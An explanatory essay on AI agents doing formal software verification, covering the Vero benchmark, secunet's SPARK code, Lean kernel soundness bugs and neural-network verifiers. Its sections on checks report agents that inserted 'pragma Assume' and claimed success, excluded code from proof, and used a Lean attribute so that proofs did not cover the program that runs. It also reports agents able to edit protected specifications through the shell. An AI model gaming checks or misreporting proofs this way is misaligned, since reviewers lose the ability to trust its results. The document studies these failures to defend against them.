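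Some properties are harder to specify than others. For the NTT, NIST had already written the specification, and the team had to copy it faithfully. Specifying post-compromise security requires deciding what the attacker can steal, when the theft ends and how many messages must pass before the conversation counts as safe again. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that writing such specifications for real code was also "a stress test for the literature".

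Cryptography is a favourable case for verification because researchers have spent decades defining what security means. Nobody has published a comparable standard for most of the software around an AI system, such as the rules for which agent may read which file. Agents can help draft such a standard, as they did in both projects, but people still have to judge the result.

Some of the work only has to be done once. The next program for the same processor can reuse DeepMind's model of ARM instructions, just as new algorithms in SymCrypt reuse the libraries built for ML-KEM. But each program also needs its own security requirements. Chaudhuri, quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, says there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

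## Agents that write a program together with its proof

The agents that worked on SymCrypt and Signal proved theorems about existing programs. An agent that also writes the program can choose a design that is easy to prove, but then only the specification constrains the program. The specification of the data gate, for example, only limits the total number of bytes the gate transmits. A gate that drops every message satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. An agent whose only task is to satisfy the specification might write that gate, though an engineer would not, because engineers know that some messages should get through even if nobody wrote this down.

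*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar case in which a database still passed its tests after a coding agent made it six times faster by having it stop storing the data.

### A slower program with an easier proof

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) is a benchmark in which agents write programs and prove them correct in Lean. One of its projects solves the assignment problem, which is to give every worker one job at the lowest total cost. The usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, takes 409 lines in the reference version and keeps complicated records of partial assignments. Proving that its answer has the lowest cost requires an invariant that connects those records to the best possible cost at every step.

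Three of the four agent configurations instead wrote a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the one with the lowest cost. The program is so close to the specification that the proof is a simple induction over the list of assignments. All three proved all 19 specifications, but only 12 when they had to use the reference program.

But 10 workers have about 3.6 million possible assignments, and 20 workers have 2.4 × 10^18, so the agents' program would be too slow to be useful in practice. The specifications did not mention speed. De Moura suggested using such a slow program as the specification for a fast one. The agents wrote only the slow program, so they skipped the difficult part of the proof.

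### How Vero works

Ye and colleagues built Vero from 43 real software projects. Thirty were written in Python and 13 in Rocq or the verification languages Dafny and Verus. The projects include calendar arithmetic, cryptography, a distributed key-value store and blockchain contracts. Language models translated each project into several Lean modules, and people approved every stage. The Python projects had no formal specifications, so a language model drafted them from the documentation and tests, and people reviewed the drafts.

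Each Vero project sets the data types, the type of every function and the specifications in advance. The projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. In proof-only mode, the agent receives working code and must prove that it meets the specifications. In code-and-proof mode, the agent must also write the code. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because an unproved specification could hide a bug. Each run had a 90-minute limit.

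| Model | Projects solved, code and proof | Projects solved, proof only | Specifications proved, code and proof | Cost per solved project, code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 87% | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 60% | $248 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65% | $464 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47% | $317 |

The costs are partly estimates. The configuration that cost the most per run cost the least per solved project, because most of the money spent on the others went to projects they never finished.

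Only the strongest configuration solved more projects when it wrote the code itself. The others solved at least as many when they were given working code. On a data-compression project, Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications in proof-only mode. It proved none in code-and-proof mode because it left three functions blank and the project did not compile.

### Why agents left projects unfinished

Ten of the 43 projects were not solved by any configuration in either mode. One of these is a "piggybank" contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money until its owner withdraws it. Every configuration proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. Each of the 17 concerns a single call, such as the requirement that inserting a negative amount fails, and an agent can prove it by going through the cases. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole history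 of calls. One of them requires that the contract's recorded balance always match the money it holds when no payments are pending.

Like the theorem about the gate, this needs an invariant, and no amount of work on a single call will produce one.

Ye and colleagues attribute many of the failures to properties that span modules, but their own measurements suggest that module boundaries matter little. Specifications that mention another module failed hardly more often than others. The failure rate was about 15 percentage points higher for specifications that use a supplied definition, which the proof has to unfold, and about 12 points higher for those that call the same function repeatedly.

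The agents that finished projects built libraries of lemmas. In the median of the 82 successful runs, lemmas that the agent had stated itself made up more than 70% of the proof text, and in 80 of the runs at least one lemma helped prove two or more specifications. For example, one contract records deposits in a tree of hashes, and a specification requires that a batch of deposits has the same effect as the same deposits made one at a time. A direct induction on the batch fails because each step depends on the previous deposits having left the contract in a valid state. GPT-5.5 made the induction work by proving a stronger statement, all of which could be assumed at each step: the state stays valid, the new deposits appear at the end of the list, and the tree's height and two other settings do not change.

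Opus 4.8 got stuck on an algebra project because it had written a function that behaved like one in the specifications but was defined differently, and it then had to prove a lemma that the two agree. Its working files contain attempts at this lemma in 16 places, with the same statement but different proof commands. It could have avoided the problem by copying the definition from the specifications into its program. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* makes the more general point that a formal model produced quickly by a language model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about.

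Vero dates from August 2026, and newer models would probably do better. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 proof tasks from Lean projects. Without special tools, they solved between 93 and 100. These tasks are easier than a Vero project because the code is already written and the agent only has to prove one theorem at a time. But Lwin also reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a connected development of 28,600 lines of Lean, with some strategic guidance from a person.

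### Security software in Ada

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger collection of programs that agents wrote at the German company secunet. It includes classical and post-quantum cryptography, software for encrypted connections (TLS, SSH and the VPN protocol IKEv2), a certificate authority and a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system. Agents wrote all but 1,800 of the collection's 77,700 lines.

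The language is SPARK, a subset of Ada that suits formal analysis. The GNATprove tool turns a SPARK program into proof obligations, statements that must be true if the program meets its specification, and passes them to automated solvers. The agent first wrote tests and contracts, then the code with its loop invariants, and then ran GNATprove. For each unproved obligation, it had to decide whether the cause was a bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limitation of the solver, then try again. The solvers could not prove two obligations, so the agent proved them in Isabelle. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code, contracts or proofs.

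GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in the collection, but these proofs guarantee much more for some parts of the code than for others. For the hash functions, AES encryption and the key-exchange function X25519, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right result. For every post-quantum algorithm and every protocol, it proved mainly that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. The proof of secunet's version of ML-KEM, a post-quantum algorithm, therefore guarantees less than the proof of SymCrypt's version, which also shows that the code computes the right result.

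Philipp estimates, from one comparison, that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labour than comparable verification by hand. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors, while the agents needed six hours of supervision. Including the time spent on review and on instructions for the agents lowers the factor from 40 to about 20. The saving may well be large, but it is for a proof that does not specify what FrodoKEM should output.

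That omission let a mistake through. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and one step packs a message into a table of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove accepted the code because it had no run-time errors, and the code also passed the official test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs) for the smallest size. The test vectors for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. Philipp classes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "incomplete" seems more accurate than "wrong", since the proof did not cover the packing rule at all.

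### Two fields in the wrong order

The SSH program had a similar defect that is small enough to show in full. SSH is a protocol for logging in to another computer. After a handshake, both computers derive several keys from a shared secret. The standard, RFC 4253, computes each key as

HASH(*K* ∥ *H* ∥ *X* ∥ *session_id*)

where ∥ joins strings together, *K* is the shared secret, *H* is a hash of the handshake, and *X* is a letter that determines which key comes out. The agent put *X* before *H*. A simplified version of its function looks like this in SPARK, where `&` joins strings:

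```
function Derive_Key (K, H, ID : Bytes; X : Byte) return Digest is
  (Hash (K & X & H & ID));
```

The specification required only that the program have no run-time errors, so GNATprove had to check, for example, that the joined string fits its type. The function passed, although every key it returns is wrong.

The handshake succeeded too, because it depends on *H*, not on the derived keys. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and decryption failed.

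One might try to strengthen the specification by requiring both computers to derive the same key. Two copies of the faulty program satisfy that as well, since they make the same mistake. A specification that exposes the defect has to contain the formula from the standard:

```
Post => Derive_Key'Result = Hash (K & H & X & ID)
```

This line requires the result to equal the hash of the four fields in the right order. GNATprove cannot prove this until the agent corrects the order in the faulty function.

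However, if an agent misreads the standard and writes both the function and this line, it may swap the fields in both places, and the proof will still succeed. Tests that the agent writes for itself can miss the error for the same reason. OpenSSH is a better check because its programmers worked from the standard independently, although a test against OpenSSH covers only the messages that the test sends.

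### Getting round the checks

In the first version of ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it inserted `pragma Assume`, a command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using `pragma Assume` this way but marked many pieces of code as outside the scope of the proof, which also removes their proof obligations.

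A written prohibition had failed on curve25519-dalek too, and Sun and colleagues replaced it with an automatic check. Philipp relied on written rules and human review because some code, such as network socket handling, has to stay outside the proof. A program could still compare the excluded code with a list that a person has approved.

During Vero's development, an agent tasked with computing the minimum-weight path through a network found a subtler trick. It defined a function as "the answer that satisfies the specification", which makes the proof trivial but gives the computer nothing to run. It then used a Lean attribute that makes the compiler run a different function instead, a real path-finding algorithm. The theorem was true, and the program that ran agreed with the reference on 20,440 test networks, but the proof did not apply to that program. No stronger specification would prevent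 this, so Ye and colleagues made the grader reject the attribute.

### Who checks the specification

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now lead the company Proofcraft, warn that using AI to automate specifications may give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. The evidence so far supports them. The essay *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines a project whose specifications came largely from a language model. The project's model of data sharing defines an import as permitted if the policy allows unsigned data or the data is signed. The model then includes an assertion that importing unsigned data is not permitted if the policy does not allow it. This assertion only restates the definition, so it would remain true however badly the real system checked signatures.

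Human review, the obvious way to catch faulty specifications, missed some in Vero. While preparing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was false or impossible to satisfy. This exposed 38 defective specifications in nine of the 43 projects, including some that people had already reviewed. For example, one specification required a decoder to accept the character "=" as padding, and another required it to reject a range of characters that includes "=". GPT-5.5 proved that no program could satisfy both. Most of the other defects were mistranslated definitions or missing conditions, such as a requirement that two inputs have the same length.

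These proofs can expose specifications that are too strong but not those that are too weak, such as secunet's specification for SSH, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy. Ye and colleagues therefore still rely on people to judge whether the specifications are complete.

Reviewers also have to check that the specification describes the program that actually runs. Anthropic's FlashProve produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's developers do not promise that the paper, the protocol they proved correct in Lean and the running code all match. People have to read the Lean statements to check this, and the developers supply a visual tool to help.

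Tests can catch some of what reviewers miss, as the test vectors did for FrodoKEM. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, said that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further defects in the verified code, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. Tests can also find bugs in software that a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that feeding random inputs to a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime that the program depends on.

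Existing tests can also supply specifications. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude turn fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, into formal specifications for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. Claude then proved that the compiled code would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs, which total about 180 million lines. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs. Claude had less to invent because a fuzz test already determines which function to call and with what kind of input. However, the specifications are modest, since a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers.

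Another check is to run the proof on a program that should fail, as DeepMind's team did with two old bugs in Signal. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes real bugs where a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the later fix, but the project's own tests do not.

The method would have helped with SSH even if nobody knew which order of fields was right. If someone had swapped two fields and run GNATprove again, both versions would have passed, showing that the specification does not determine the order and needs another condition. The method does not help if the specification requires the wrong order. That error can be found only by comparison with the standard or with an independent program.

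### Aristotle and &Truth

Companies have begun to sell or promise tools for this kind of work. On 27 October 2026 Harmonic announced that Aristotle, its system for mathematical proofs, can now verify software in C and chip designs in Verilog. Inc. Russia reports that chip makers, including Nvidia, are testing it, and CNA reports that Nvidia's venture-capital arm has invested in Harmonic. Aristotle's published score on Lwin's 100 proof tasks is 69, lower than the general coding agents' scores, though it ran under different conditions.

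&Truth emerged with $70 million in funding two days after Harmonic's announcement. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, describes the company's plan, so far only a statement of intent, to check code in many programming languages, produce proofs that others can inspect, and release the basic libraries as open-source software.

Harmonic's Aristotle is a more concrete example. CNA reports that, according to the fusion laboratory DIII-D, Aristotle rebuilt part of the laboratory's reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. A paper and a short prompt are not a formal specification, so someone, or Aristotle itself, had to choose which properties the new software must satisfy. CNA does not report what those properties were.

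## The false Collatz disproof: errors in the proof-checking tools

The proofs about SymCrypt and Signal count because Lean's kernel accepted them. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI help, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The kernel accepted this file too, but the proof was bogus.

Collatz conjectured that every whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry` and no added axioms. Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted the file, but the version used was a week out of date.

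On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a bug in the kernel, reduced it to a small proof of `False`, and reported the bug. According to de Moura's postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix an hour later. The corrected version (Lean, 2026) is also dated 28 July.

### What the kernel did not check

In Lean, people define a new type by listing the ways to build its values. The bug concerned definitions of roughly this shape:

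```
inductive Labelled (A : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | item : A → Labelled A n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled Tree 7 → Tree
```

A value of type `Labelled A n` holds one item of type `A`. The number `n` is part of the type but does not appear in the value, so Lean's developers call it a phantom parameter. A tree is either a leaf or a node that holds another tree, wrapped in `Labelled` with `n` set to 7.

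Because the definition of `Tree` uses `Tree` inside `Labelled`, the kernel makes a private copy of `Labelled` specialised to trees and checks the copy. The copy only has to hold a tree, so it omits the 7. The kernel therefore never checked what was in the 7's place, and a meaningless expression could go there.

Ordinary source code cannot exploit this, because the part of Lean that translates source code for the kernel does its own check of the position. But a Lean file can also run programs while Lean processes it, and these programs can send definitions straight to the kernel.

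The exploit put an expression in the unchecked position that reads a field from a record but names the wrong record type. Nanoda did examine that position, but the old version did not compare the named type with the record's actual type. The file therefore needed two unrelated bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

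### Why one proof of False is enough

`False` is a proposition that should have no proof. Lean's logic allows anyone who has one to prove whatever they like:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

The justification is a proof by cases, with one case for each way of proving `False`. There are no ways to prove it, so there are no cases to check.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) demonstrates, with the kernel's strictest setting, that `False` can be used to prove 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by four billion gives a proof that zero equals four billion. The data gate that let four gigabytes through could then be proved to have transmitted zero bytes and kept to its limit. Kumar could likewise have used `False` to prove the Collatz conjecture as easily as its negation.

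The bug matters mainly for proofs from untrusted authors, which Brossard advises organisations to recheck with a corrected kernel. It casts little doubt on proofs written in good faith, because nobody writes a malformed definition like this by accident.

### More bugs in August

The Collatz bug was the second that summer. Six days earlier, Lean had released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That earlier bug could not get past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Comparator runs the submitted file in a sandbox, exports the finished definitions and proofs as plain data, and compares them with the requested theorem. The Collatz bug got past comparator because the bad definition survives the export.

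Lean's 10 August release notes list three more soundness bugs, which let the checker accept a false theorem. One of them also affected comparator. The kernel applies special rules to propositions, but it failed to recognise some expressions that could turn out to describe one. Another arose because a user could choose a name that clashed with those the kernel generates for its private copies.

On 21 August Lean fixed several other errors, some of which OpenAI's internal models had found. The subtlest involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal, which sometimes fails to detect that they are. To save time, the kernel inferred that *a* equals *c* if it had already found that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*. The inference is correct, but the test might have missed that equality if it had compared *a* and *c* directly, so the kernel's answer depended on what it had compared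 earlier.

A file could use this to get two different answers while the kernel built a single induction rule. In the example preserved as Lean's `rec-missing-ih` test, one half of the rule expects four arguments and the other supplies three, which leads to a proof of `False`.

Another flaw involved the same mistake as the one in the data gate. Lean counts how many places use each object in memory, and it stored this count in 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a file could make the count overflow, causing Lean to release memory that was still in use. An attacker could build on this to produce a proof of `False`.

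In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof of the theorem. Some Lean proofs run a compiled program and accept its answer, and the flaw was in a function that extracts substrings, not in the kernel. SymCrypt's proofs also rely on compiled code for some steps (Philipp, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, 2026), so their trusted base includes Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

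### Many attempts against one test

Kleppmann's argument that a hallucinated proof does little harm depends on the checker rejecting it. When proofs took a lot of work to write, few wrong ones reached the checker, and most of those came from people who wanted to find their mistakes. Agents make many more attempts. If one wrong attempt in a million happens to exploit a flaw in the checker, thirty wrong attempts have a 0.003% chance of a false success, but a million have a 63% chance. Such large numbers are not unusual, since the prover from He and colleagues proposed millions of steps for seL4 theorems that it failed to prove.

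Training can make this much worse. If developers reward a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, the model becomes more likely to repeat any trick that works. A false statement has no valid proof, so only attempts that exploit a flaw in the checker are rewarded. De Moura, whom Brossard quotes, expects more such incidents because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

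*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, and that experienced Lean programmers will discuss it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Max's reason is that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat.

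Thomas also expects models to find more bugs and to cheat, but thinks that people will catch them quickly. Because the exported proof is inert data, programmers can examine it in many ways without running the attacker's code. For instance, writing the bad Collatz definition back out as source code immediately produces an error. According to Max, everyone who reviewed Kumar's file, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. Kumar meant the file as a cheeky launch for a company that uses Candle, a proof checker that has itself been proved correct.

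Thomas's argument is persuasive for a famous conjecture, where a surprising result attracts experts. It is less reassuring for software, because an agent's proof that an access-control component is correct surprises nobody and may therefore go unexamined. Thomas also worries about small exploits buried in very large proofs. According to the Hindustan Times, the organisation behind Lean declared "full confidence" in one very large proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, a day after it was announced. The organisation had run the code through Lean's checker after the summer's repairs, which counts in the proof's favour.

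### Several checkers instead of one

If two checkers each had a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a given wrong proof and failed independently, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a trillion. Lean FRO therefore runs a public arena to which anyone can submit a kernel. The arena includes the official C++ kernel, two Rust kernels called Nanoda and nanobruijn, and lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean that its developers hope to prove correct.

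But the failures are not fully independent. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. An attacker can also combine separate bugs in one file, as Kumar did. One of the bogus proofs that prompted the August fixes passed both the official kernel and Nanoda, though Lean's developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

Still, the evidence favours using several checkers. An up-to-date Nanoda rejects the Collatz file, and Nanoda also caught both exploits of the remembered comparisons. De Moura's postmortem concludes that independent checking still works if people keep every checker current. That seems right, though a second checker helps mainly where different people have worked out the rules separately.

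Keeping the kernel small is another defence, but Lean's kernel has to do complicated work on inductive types, and several of the summer's bugs were in that part. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler definitions, so that a checker for a simpler logic can validate them. It also caught both exploits. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a reply to the Collatz incident, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

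### Evidence that a small program can check

A second kernel does not help with verifiers such as Verus and GNATprove, which rely on an automated solver being correct. Verus accepts a program if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query about it, meaning that no case violates the specification. If Z3 found a violating case, it could output that case for anyone to check, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to inspect.

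A certificate supplies the missing evidence. Suppose a solver reports that no choice of true or false for *x* and *y* satisfies all four of these conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

Its certificate can consist of two further lines, each with a list of the earlier lines it uses:

- Line 5: *x*, from 1 and 2. If *x* were false, line 1 would make *y* true, and line 2 would fail.
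- Line 6: contradiction, from 5, 3 and 4. Line 5 makes *x* true, line 3 makes *y* true, and line 4 fails.

Finding these lines can take a long search, but the checker doesn't need to search because it only follows the references. For inequalities, the certificate gives a multiplier for each one. For example, multiplying *x* ≥ 3, *y* ≥ 2 and *x* + *y* ≤ 4 each by 1 and combining them gives the contradiction 5 ≤ 4. If a bug in the solver produces a false claim, the checker rejects its certificate. The same approach can be used for claims about neural networks.

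A proof checker must itself be correct, and some widely used ones are not. The program drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it treats −010 as −8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the second condition is written as −010, drat-trim finds a contradiction and accepts a one-line "proof" that the formula cannot be satisfied.

### Removing Z3 from the trusted base

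In November 2026, Philipp, whose agents wrote the Ada security software at secunet, reported a system in which agents built verified certificate checkers. The agents modified Z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. They specified a checker in Isabelle, proved that it accepts only valid claims, and generated a slow reference version from the proof. They then wrote a fast version in Rust and verified it with Verus. People reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs.

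Since Verus relies on Z3, the fast checkers at first depended on the solver they were meant to replace. The agents removed this circularity by certifying every answer Z3 gave while Verus verified the checkers. Another program compared each query with a fresh translation from AIR, the intermediate language Verus uses just before it writes the queries.

All 3,726 queries from 20 crates (Rust packages) passed. Two separately written checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a different verified chain handled the other 16, which involve arithmetic on numbers with a fixed number of bits.

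| Code | Queries | Verification by Verus | Certification and translation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for answer-set programs, a kind of logic program | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| Checker for Z3's certificates | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| Checker for true-or-false formulas | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example crates | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

Philipp concludes that checking takes about as long as verification. That is true of the total time, but one crate accounts for most of it, and for the other 19, checking took about five times as long as verification. Even so, ten minutes on a laptop is not long.

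Despite their number, the queries cover a narrow range of code. Nine of the example crates came from Philipp's own tutorial, an agent wrote the other eight, and the remaining three crates are the checkers. None was third-party code, and Philipp does not claim the same coverage for other programs. The Rust checker for Z3's certificates has nearly 46,000 lines, so confidence in it has to come from its proof.

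Distrust of Z3 was justified. In tests, Z3 reported a satisfiable formula about finite sets as unsatisfiable, although Verus never uses the finite-set feature. Z3's maintainers closed all three of Philipp's reports within days, two of them with a fix.

Much of Verus remains trusted, including its standard library and the translation from Rust to AIR. Philipp knows of three bugs in that translation, each of which lets an ordinary crate prove a false statement. The certificate checkers would not catch these bugs, because the translation produces the wrong query and Z3 answers it correctly. The trusted base also includes the Rust compiler, Isabelle's kernel, the specifications and several programs that read input files and were not reviewed by a human.

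Philipp then planted defects to see whether the system would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary code around them failed in six places. For example, an agent could not change a protected specification with its editing tool, but could with a shell command. One altered checker passed verification but printed "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof whenever a certain variable was set, because the checker's own correctness proof did not cover the lines that print the verdict.

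The agents' own tests had also missed serious errors. Reviewing agents rejected the model of AIR in four of six rounds. In one of those four, they got the system to certify a bogus query by using a symbol that two of its programs read differently. Philipp fixed all the gaps found. The guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them.

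## The neural-network verification competition: proving properties of trained networks

All the proofs so far concern code that a person or an agent wrote. A trained network's behaviour is learned, so there is no programmer's invariant to recover. But the network is still a fixed mathematical function, so one can ask whether every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen programs that answer such questions. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared these verifiers on the same problems since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

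### What a query contains

A query consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the outputs must have for every input in the set. The usual example is local robustness. A network might assign one of ten labels to small colour images, and label a particular photograph "cat". The photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The input set contains every image in which each of these numbers differs from the original by at most ε, and the property is that "cat" still gets the highest score.

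If ε is 1/255, each colour value can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That gives three choices for most of the 3,072 values, so a proof has to cover roughly 10^1466 images.

A verifier can settle a query by either proving the property or finding a counterexample, such as a slightly altered photograph that the network mislabels. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

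Queries can also express other requirements. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and ten properties restrict their advice for given ranges of the five inputs. For networks that help run databases, some queries require that a larger input never produce a smaller estimate.

### An example with two neurons

Most networks in the competition use ReLU neurons. ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is called active if *z* is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network is linear and easy to analyse.

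Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between −1 and 1, and computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

The property to prove is that *y* is at most 2.5.

The crudest method computes a range for each quantity in turn. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and *y* is at most 4. This bound is far too high, because the first neuron outputs 2 only when both inputs are 1, and the second neuron then outputs 0. Computing the ranges separately ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs.

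Linear bounds keep some of that information. For *z* between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(*z*) lies on or below the straight line *z*/2 + 1. Using this line for both neurons gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The *x*₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. Carrying ranges or lines through a network layer by layer like this is called bound propagation. It is fast, but here it still fails to prove the property.

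The remaining option is to consider the active and inactive cases separately.

| First neuron | Second neuron | *y* equals | *y* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

So *y* never exceeds 2, and the property holds. If the property had been *y* ≤ 1.9, the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 would have been a counterexample.

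Branch and bound combines the two methods by splitting a case only when its bound is not good enough. If the first neuron is inactive, *y* is ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is at most 2, so that case needs no further work. If it is active, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier must also split the second neuron and ends with three cases instead of four.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each neuron that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of combinations, so *n* such neurons give 2^*n* combinations. All of them occur if each neuron has its own input. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.

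Branch and bound usually avoids most of these cases, but not always. Suppose a network contains ten copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, and adds up their outputs. The true maximum is 20. To prove that the sum is at most 20.5, a verifier has to finish splitting every copy, because a single unfinished one leaves the bound at 21. Each copy takes three cases, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. A person would notice that the copies are independent and bound each one separately, with 30 cases in total. The helicopter's engineers could divide their software in this way, but trained networks rarely divide into independent parts, since a neuron typically feeds many others in the next layer.

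Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark also illustrates a general reason to expect trouble, by turning 3-SAT, a famous hard problem, into questions about networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

A simple version of the translation writes true as 1 and false as 0. The example condition fails only if *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1. The neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 then and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. With one such neuron per condition, their sum is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so two more neurons per variable *x* compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is 0 if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. These values are added up over all the variables to give a second sum. The query is whether both sums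 can be 0 at once.

The four contradictory conditions used earlier to explain certificates would become a network with two inputs and eight neurons. A verifier that settled every such query quickly could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no method can do that.

Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. The benchmark has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables each, and Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers settled all of the formulas in 2026.

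### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. It uses linear bounds and branch and bound, as in the example, and performs well because of how it chooses the lines and how many cases it handles at a time.

The α stands for the slopes of the lines *below* each ReLU. Any line α*z* with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(*z*), so the slope can be chosen to tighten the bound. In the example, slope 1 for both neurons gives *y* ≥ 2*x*₁, which could be as low as −2. Slope ½ gives a lower bound of −1, and slope 0 gives 0, the true minimum. In a deep network the best slopes are not obvious, so α,β-CROWN searches for them by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the bound is still correct if the search finds poor slopes, only looser.

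The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that use the splits. For example, a network might compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which is never positive. When the neuron is inactive, the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the input ranges alone only give an upper bound of 2. But an inactive neuron also means that *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0, so subtracting β(*x*₁ + *x*₂) for any β ≥ 0 cannot lower the value. Any upper bound on the result therefore also holds for the output. With β = 1 the terms cancel and the bound drops to 0. The same kind of multipliers appear in a certificate for inequalities, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them along with the slopes.

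Nearly all of this is arithmetic on large arrays, so the verifier can use GPUs to bound many cases in parallel. It also adds inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neurons, and for smaller networks it can call Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

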